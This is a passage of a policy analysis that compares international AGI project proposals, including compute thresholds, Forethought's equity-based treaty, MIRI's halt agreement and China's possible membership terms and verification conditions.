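To remain in good standing, a country must not train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of them had advanced the frontier.

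A non-member could therefore use ten times as much computing power as most of these models needed and keep all its benefits. This makes good standing easier to maintain for a country with its own AI programme. But such a high limit would also do little to give the project a monopoly on AGI, which Forethought considers one of the project's main purposes.

There are two reasons not to exaggerate this. To reproduce Claude, a country would need Anthropic's training methods as well as computing power, and the disclosure covers most of the models, not all of them. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking computing power, but a reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26.

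Anthropic thinks that limits need to be lower. Since June it has recommended 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, a hundredth of Forethought's limit. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI to speed up this research.

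Better algorithms would also loosen the limit each year. At the rate of improvement cited by Ho and colleagues, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP in January 2028 would perform like one trained with 10^28 FLOP in January 2026, when Forethought published the number.

The project could change the limit, but Forethought does not include such changes in its list of major decisions. If the project treated a change as an ordinary decision, the United States could lower the limit to 10^25 with its own votes. A country that had planned a model at 10^26 would then need permission, although it had no part in the decision. If the change counted as a treaty amendment, it would need two-thirds of the votes.

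For most non-members, the restriction on chips would matter sooner than the training limit. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a country that already had 30,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months, but would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^27. It could not buy newer chips to shorten the run.

A limit on something other than computing power might stay useful for longer. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that AI companies use it to set common limits on their progress, but it does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning. It would also be harder for a suspicious government to check than computing power, since a foreign laboratory can report a false score more easily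 than it can hide a large data centre.

As capable models need fewer chips, it becomes easier to train them secretly and harder for a country to prove that it has not done so. The treaty requires non-members to show "verifiably" that they have kept to the limit, but it includes no inspection procedure, so they may have to prove their compliance to a body they do not control without an agreed way to do it.

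### Objections to American control

One critic of the proposal called it a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance made up of the first five founders. The critic miscounted, because the 67 percent belongs to all nine founders, and five founders would not satisfy the rule that requires six. The objection is still reasonable if applied to all nine. Countries in Latin America and the Middle East that have experienced American military intervention would have particular reason to distrust a project in which they could never outvote the United States.

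Forethought essentially replies that the alternatives are worse. If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, a non-member would get no equity and no promises. That argument depends on whether the offer would improve American behaviour, and the United States is the member best placed to break the treaty.

Another critic argued that the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed because the nuclear race it was meant to prevent had already begun, and that a race to build AGI has begun too. The comparison is a fair warning, but outside countries would give up much less under Forethought's proposal than under the Baruch Plan. They would keep their smaller AI programmes and be paid for their restraint.

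A third objection is that a project with many countries could not keep its technology secret. To address this, Forethought would limit membership, require strong security and give each founder only part of the encrypted weights. The need for secrecy is a good reason to deny later members access to the weights, but their money would then buy less than a founder's.

Some replies were hostile, but one reader argued that private development concentrates power at least as much as a joint project would. The heads of the leading companies may all be American and think alike, the reader said, while several governments would at least have different interests.

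Forethought expects many details of its 2026 proposal to be wrong, and worries about slow decisions, concentrated power and the lack of any precedent for such a project. Its earlier paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), questioned whether Western countries should centralise AGI development at all, and said that nobody had analysed the question in enough detail. In a footnote to the 2026 proposal, the author reports becoming more hesitant about it since first writing it, because AI may not improve itself as explosively as the author once expected and companies may have enough commercial reason to make AI safe.

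If these doubts are right, countries have less to fear from staying out. They might also receive less, because the United States would have little reason to give away a tenth of a successful AI project just to keep others from racing.

### An "AGI Convention" open to countries that pause

Another part of Forethought's series proposes an international convention that would give outside countries a role without requiring them to buy anything. The convention would begin when AI reached a set level of ability. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and invite other countries to draft treaties. Forethought's podcast calls this Will MacAskill's "AGI Convention".

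A panel of experts, guided by technical tests, would decide when AI had reached the threshold. Any country that verifiably paused its own frontier work, and did not steal model weights or commit other acts of aggression, could send delegates. Kenya should qualify as easily as France, because a country with no frontier AI would have nothing to pause.

The delegates could discuss matters that would affect every country, such as new weapons, the ownership of resources in space and limits on further AI development. They would provide "input", but the United States would probably still make the final decisions. Nothing in the draft treaty comes as close to an observer seat, and other countries could argue about the rules before AGI made the United States much stronger.

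A month is very little time for so many treaties, even if diplomats prepared drafts beforehand. MacAskill chose a month because the United States could pause that long without losing its lead, assuming the lead was longer than that. The convention could extend the pause if delegates needed more time.

One objection is that the United States could ignore the treaties once it had superintelligence. MacAskill suggests that delegates could agree to continue development only through an international project. Countries outside the founding group might then be able to negotiate the terms of something like Intelsat for AGI before it existed, instead of being invited to join after nine governments had divided up the votes.

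## What the proposals say and omit about China

China is the outsider best able to defeat the purpose of a joint project. Forethought wants its project to have enough of a lead to pause for a few months while researchers make AGI safe. Without Chinese restraint, the lead might be too short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt. (This is David Abecassis, not the Adrien Abecassis of the Blueprint.)

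### Co-sponsor, shareholder or rival

| Proposal | Words that bear on China | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative, Ho and colleagues | States likely to use AI in "non-peaceful ways" may have to stay out | Subject to a general test |
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | "individual powerful states like the U.S. and China" could champion it | Possible co-sponsor |
| Allied partnership, Belfield | A project shared by the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable" | Rival, too risky to admit |
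| CERN for AI, Centre for Future Generations | Full membership is for "trusted allies" | Subject to general criteria, which do not name it |
| Open Global Investment, Bostrom | Strategic rivals are "permitted and indeed encouraged to buy shares" | Possible shareholder |
| The Blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues | The United States and China are "frontier AI states" | Outside by definition |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | "China is encouraged to join" | Invited, but only as a later member |

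These differences mostly follow from each project's purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues want a worldwide ban on large training runs, which would fail if a leading AI power stayed out. Their precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the universally ratified treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Belfield wants the United States and its allies to keep a clear lead, and believes admitting China would put that lead at risk from espionage.

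Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a state buy the best chips once it met international safety standards. But he also expects the agreement to "continue and deepen" a situation in which export controls keep China from competing at the frontier. He does not explain whether China could buy the chips if it met every standard. If it could not, it would have little reason to meet them.

Forethought's proposal has a similar tension. It invites China to join, but also suggests that the project could get other countries to stop supplying states not in good standing, and names China and Russia as potential examples.

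The Blueprint excludes China for being a frontier AI state, not for its conduct or form of government. A frontier AI state can develop and keep improving frontier models independently, while a bridge power cannot. Abecassis and colleagues give no rule on whether a frontier state could ever join, or whether a Chinese university could be a "research partner". One of their main examples of getting close to the frontier on a smaller budget is DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

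Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a classic definition of multilateralism in which three or more states coordinate under general principles for a whole class of conduct. The Centre's possible tests of democracy and the rule of law fit this definition better than Belfield's list of allies and look fairer, but China would probably fail them. Chinese universities and businesses might still be able to take part, because the Centre would let organisations from non-member countries join specific programmes under strict security rules.

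Ho and colleagues mention China only as the target of American, Japanese and Dutch export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Their test of peaceful intentions could exclude China, or several other countries with large military AI programmes, depending on who applied it.

According to Bostrom, China could invest in an American AGI company while keeping its own AGI project, although the investment might require a waiver from the American government. China could also host an AGI company with foreign shareholders, because the model does not require the company to be American. Bostrom thinks China might be more willing to close its own projects for an intergovernmental body than for an American company, but he sees little prospect of the major powers closing their projects for a joint one.

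### Why Taiwan is a founder in one plan and not in another

TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, makes the most advanced AI chips for companies such as Nvidia. The United States has subsidised TSMC factories in America, but Belfield notes that the company plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. The partnership he proposes therefore needs Taiwan, and he has no reason to exclude it because he does not seek Chinese membership.

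Forethought wants China to join. It omits Taiwan from the founders to make this more likely, since the Chinese government claims Taiwan as part of its territory. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympics. Forethought also invites "economic areas", not only countries, which avoids taking a position on whether Taiwan is a country. A similar approach worked at the World Trade Organization, which China joined in December 2001 and Taiwan joined as a separate customs territory a few weeks later.

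This compromise would disadvantage Taiwan. The Netherlands becomes a founder because it has ASML, and so gets a kill switch and part of the encrypted model weights. Taiwan is at least as important to the supply chain but would get neither. Forethought also hopes to persuade TSMC to expand production and give the project priority for chips. Taiwan's government could reasonably ask for a founder's rights in return.

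The compromise might also fail to satisfy Beijing. Members would promise not to use AI to violate "any country's national sovereignty", but the draft does not settle how this applies to Taiwan. Beijing would probably read the promise as protecting its claim to the island, while Taiwan would want it to mean protection from China.

In Belfield's plan, the partnership would not seek agreements with adversaries until the last phase. China would then be negotiating with a project that had Taiwan as a member, but Belfield's discussion of that phase does not mention Taiwan.

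### China applies to join the "Intelsat for AGI"

Suppose the nine founders have signed Forethought's treaty and China applies immediately, before any other outside government has bought equity.

1. China declares that it will invest and follow the rules. Since the treaty invites China by name, it should get in unless the members vote to exclude it. There is no rule on who receives the application, how long members have to object, or what rights China has while it waits.
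2. China offers to buy equity. At the earlier estimate of $11 billion per percentage point, the 23 percent on sale would cost about $256 billion. For comparison, Abecassis and colleagues cite an expectation that China would spend nearly $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. There is no rule on the most that one country may buy, or on who comes first if companies want the same equity.
3. China accepts the training limit. Its developers would need the project's approval to train a model above 10^27 FLOP. Forethought does not list these approvals among the major decisions, so a simple majority would apply, and the United States could refuse by itself. An American company would need approval too, but from a body that its own government controlled. There is no rule on the grounds for refusal, on appeals, or on models that China trained before joining.
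4. China accepts oversight of its large training runs, to verify that the models are not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". Counting chips would not show this. Inspectors would have to test the models or study how developers trained them, and might learn valuable secrets. There is no rule on who the inspectors are, what they may see, or whether they must inspect American companies in the same way.
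5. A member calls a vote to exclude China, which takes two-thirds of the votes. At this early stage the United States might have enough votes by itself, unless the count includes unsold equity, in which case it would need almost all the other founders. There is no rule on how to count unsold equity, and no list of acceptable reasons for excluding a country.

If China waited to apply until other governments had bought equity, the United States would have a smaller share of the votes and might need other members' votes to exclude China. But less equity would be left for China to buy.

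If China were admitted and bought all 23 percent, it could also receive some of the equity reserved for countries in good standing. China has about 19 percent of the population outside the founding countries. If all 184 non-founding countries qualified, it would receive 5 ÷ 184 + 5 × 0.19, or about 1 percent of all equity.

| Which equity carries votes and counts towards the total | Calculation | China's largest share of the votes |
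|---|---|---|
| All of it | (23 + 1) ÷ 100 | 24 percent |
| Only what members have bought | 23 ÷ 90 | 25.6 percent |

Blocking a major decision would require more than a third of the votes, so China would need the support of at least one founder. If only purchased equity carried votes, it would need the support of enough of the eight smaller founders to add more than 7 of their combined 15 percentage points.

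China would then have paid more than a quarter of a $1 trillion budget. The eight smaller founders together would have paid about $167 billion, $89 billion less than China. Yet each of them would have a kill switch and part of the encrypted weights, and only founders could host the project's data centres. China would have none of these protections if the United States tried to take over the project.

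By joining, China would mainly gain the right to buy frontier chips. But the treaty does not explicitly oblige the United States to lift its export controls, so China could pay $256 billion and still be barred by American law from buying them. If it stayed out in good standing, it would receive its 1 percent without paying and could buy API access. It could also keep training models below 10^27 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were well below that limit. Staying out therefore looks like the better deal for China unless the United States firmly promises to allow the chip sales.

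Besides a commitment to respect sovereignty, Forethought wants a commitment not to use AI "to persecute people on its own soil", which presumably applies to every member government. Beijing might refuse this condition too. Forethought does not define persecution or say who would judge it, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept a judgement by the United States and its allies on how it polices its own population.

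### Six conditions that most of the proposals leave open

China would face similar uncertainty under the other proposals. A Chinese negotiator would need answers on at least six points.

- Verification on Chinese soil. Hausenloy and colleagues make signatories responsible for checking one another and compare this to inspecting hardware, which may require physical access to data centres. They do not establish a right of entry. Belfield hopes that cryptographic methods could let inspectors check some facts remotely without seeing the underlying data, but he discusses them as part of an arms control agreement with China, not as a condition of membership.
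- Existing Chinese models. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times MAGIC's limit but only 1/250 of Forethought's. MAGIC would ban new training runs of that size, but its authors do not specify whether people could go on using a model from before the ban. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1, so China could not withdraw it even if it agreed to.
- Relief from chip controls. MAGIC's members would impose export controls on states that stayed out or broke the rules, which implies that a compliant China could buy chips. But nobody promises to repeal the controls that already exist, or sets a date for doing so.
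- Staff vetting. According to Belfield, many secure government facilities require staff to be citizens and to have no close family in a hostile state. Such rules could exclude an American researcher with parents in Shanghai as well as a Chinese one.
- Access to weights. Of these designs, MAGIC comes closest to letting Chinese scientists work alongside American ones on the most advanced models, but no government is entitled to a place in the laboratory. Forethought reserves the encrypted weights for founders.
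- Certification of compliance. Under Forethought's treaty, members would vote on whether to enforce the rules against China. A government accused of cheating would want technical experts to establish the facts first.

Security is the most common reason given for excluding China, but exclusion wouldn't remove the risk of spying. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Fuchs was a German refugee with British citizenship, so he came from an ally. A project with no Chinese members would still need strict vetting, so the security argument depends on how much more danger Chinese members would add.

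### Would it be better to settle the terms now?

There is a reasonable case for leaving these points open. None of the authors can negotiate for a government, and a detailed list of demands could give Chinese and American politicians something to reject before talks had begun. A fixed list would also make it harder for governments to trade one condition for another. China, for example, might accept more inspections in return for more chips. The founders of the original Intelsat left the permanent terms to a later conference, and latecomers got a better deal as a result.

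An invitation to join can also be useless to China if the proposal doesn't state the terms. Hausenloy and colleagues want "early credible commitments" that every nation can participate, but China cannot judge whether a commitment is credible without knowing what participation would require. American politicians could add conditions that they knew China would refuse, then blame China for staying out. Leaving questions open also favours whoever decides them later, which in Forethought's project would usually be the United States.

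Forethought's aims are in tension. It counts "fewer concessions to authoritarian countries" as an advantage of its project over one led by the United Nations, and a lower chance of including China as a disadvantage. It proposes no founding role for China because it presumes the United States would refuse. These assessments are honest, but China might conclude that the invitation was mainly meant to make an American-led project look more inclusive.

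It makes sense to leave the price of membership and the number of Chinese staff to negotiators. But inspections and access to chips determine whether China has anything to gain from applying, so a proposal could offer a few principles on these without fixing every detail. For instance, it could promise that inspectors would treat American and Chinese data centres alike, and that export controls would end after a set period of compliance.

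### MIRI's offer of a council seat

Scher and colleagues are much more definite about China's role. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that would govern it. They give China this position because they think no halt could work without China. Other states with significant power or control over part of AI development could join the council later.

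The agreement would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main rules would apply to China and the United States alike:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.
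- Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices to reduce the need for visits.
- Governments would restrict research into better AI algorithms, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

The agreement would also support the two governments' independent efforts to check on each other, so they would not have to trust the inspectors fully. Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips by looking at sales records and electricity use, among other things.

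Equal treatment is easier to offer in an agreement to stop development. Such an agreement creates no new model whose weights a Chinese scientist could steal, and no profits to divide. China would also have less reason to fear that the United States was using the project to gain a lead. Still, inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Ho and colleagues point out that negotiators struggled to agree on verification for chemical weapons and failed to agree on it for biological ones.

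Under the agreement, the United States would lose its technological lead, and Chinese companies could not train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. People could keep using existing AI, but neither country would get the more powerful systems that the joint projects promise. Scher and colleagues think the agreement is worthwhile because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They admit that the political will for it does not exist, and a government that thought the danger was much smaller would probably refuse.

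Giving China a seat would not necessarily give other countries more say in the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to use their influence to bring in nearly all other countries, offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The two governments would sanction countries that still declined, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Kenya would have to follow rules made by a council on which it had no seat, much as it would under Forethought's plan, but with two powerful governments in charge instead of one.

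### What China has proposed

In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, the Chinese government argues that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

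Few of the designs would meet these standards. Belfield's partnership would be exclusive, and the Centre's possible democracy test would treat countries differently because of their political systems. MAGIC would be open to all nations in principle, but would use chip controls against those that refused to sign. MIRI's council would give China a privileged position, which is hard to reconcile with China's support for equal rights.

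In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in that city. The organisation would coordinate AI governance and help developing countries gain access to the technology. China left the membership terms to talks with interested countries. It did not propose that members build a frontier model together, so the organisation would be an alternative to American-led governance rather than a rival joint AGI project.

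A developing country might still have to choose between American and Chinese help. A draft State Department letter on Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, suggested that members should not join a rival Chinese organisation. If an American-led AGI project adopted the same condition, a country could lose the project's benefits by accepting help from China.

China has some common ground with America and Europe on regulation. Belfield notes that a draft Chinese AI law used a compute threshold, as American and European rules did, and that China's leadership had committed to setting up an AI safety body. But Natorski observes that governments' international commitments on AI have mostly been non-binding. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, China signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. Letting foreign inspectors examine a Chinese company's training runs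 would be a much bigger step.

### Chips, distillation and distrust

American AI companies, including OpenAI, have accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models.

The dispute exposes a gap in Forethought's treaty, which forbids "cyber attacks or other aggressive action" against members but does not mention distillation. A non-member in good standing can buy API access, which is what a developer needs to distil a model. China could stay below 10^27 FLOP, pay for every answer and still train a strong imitation of the project's AI. The United States might call distillation aggression and try to end China's good standing, while China would reply that it had broken no rule. The project could ban distillation in its terms of service, as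 American companies do, but it would still have to detect violations and decide whether to punish the company or the country.

Chip policy makes the United States and China distrust each other. American officials worry that chips sold to China will strengthen its armed forces. China has to consider that a change of policy in Washington, such as the order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, could end any promised access to chips or APIs. The United States has also loosened some of its chip controls, which may have eased tensions but gives China less reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips.
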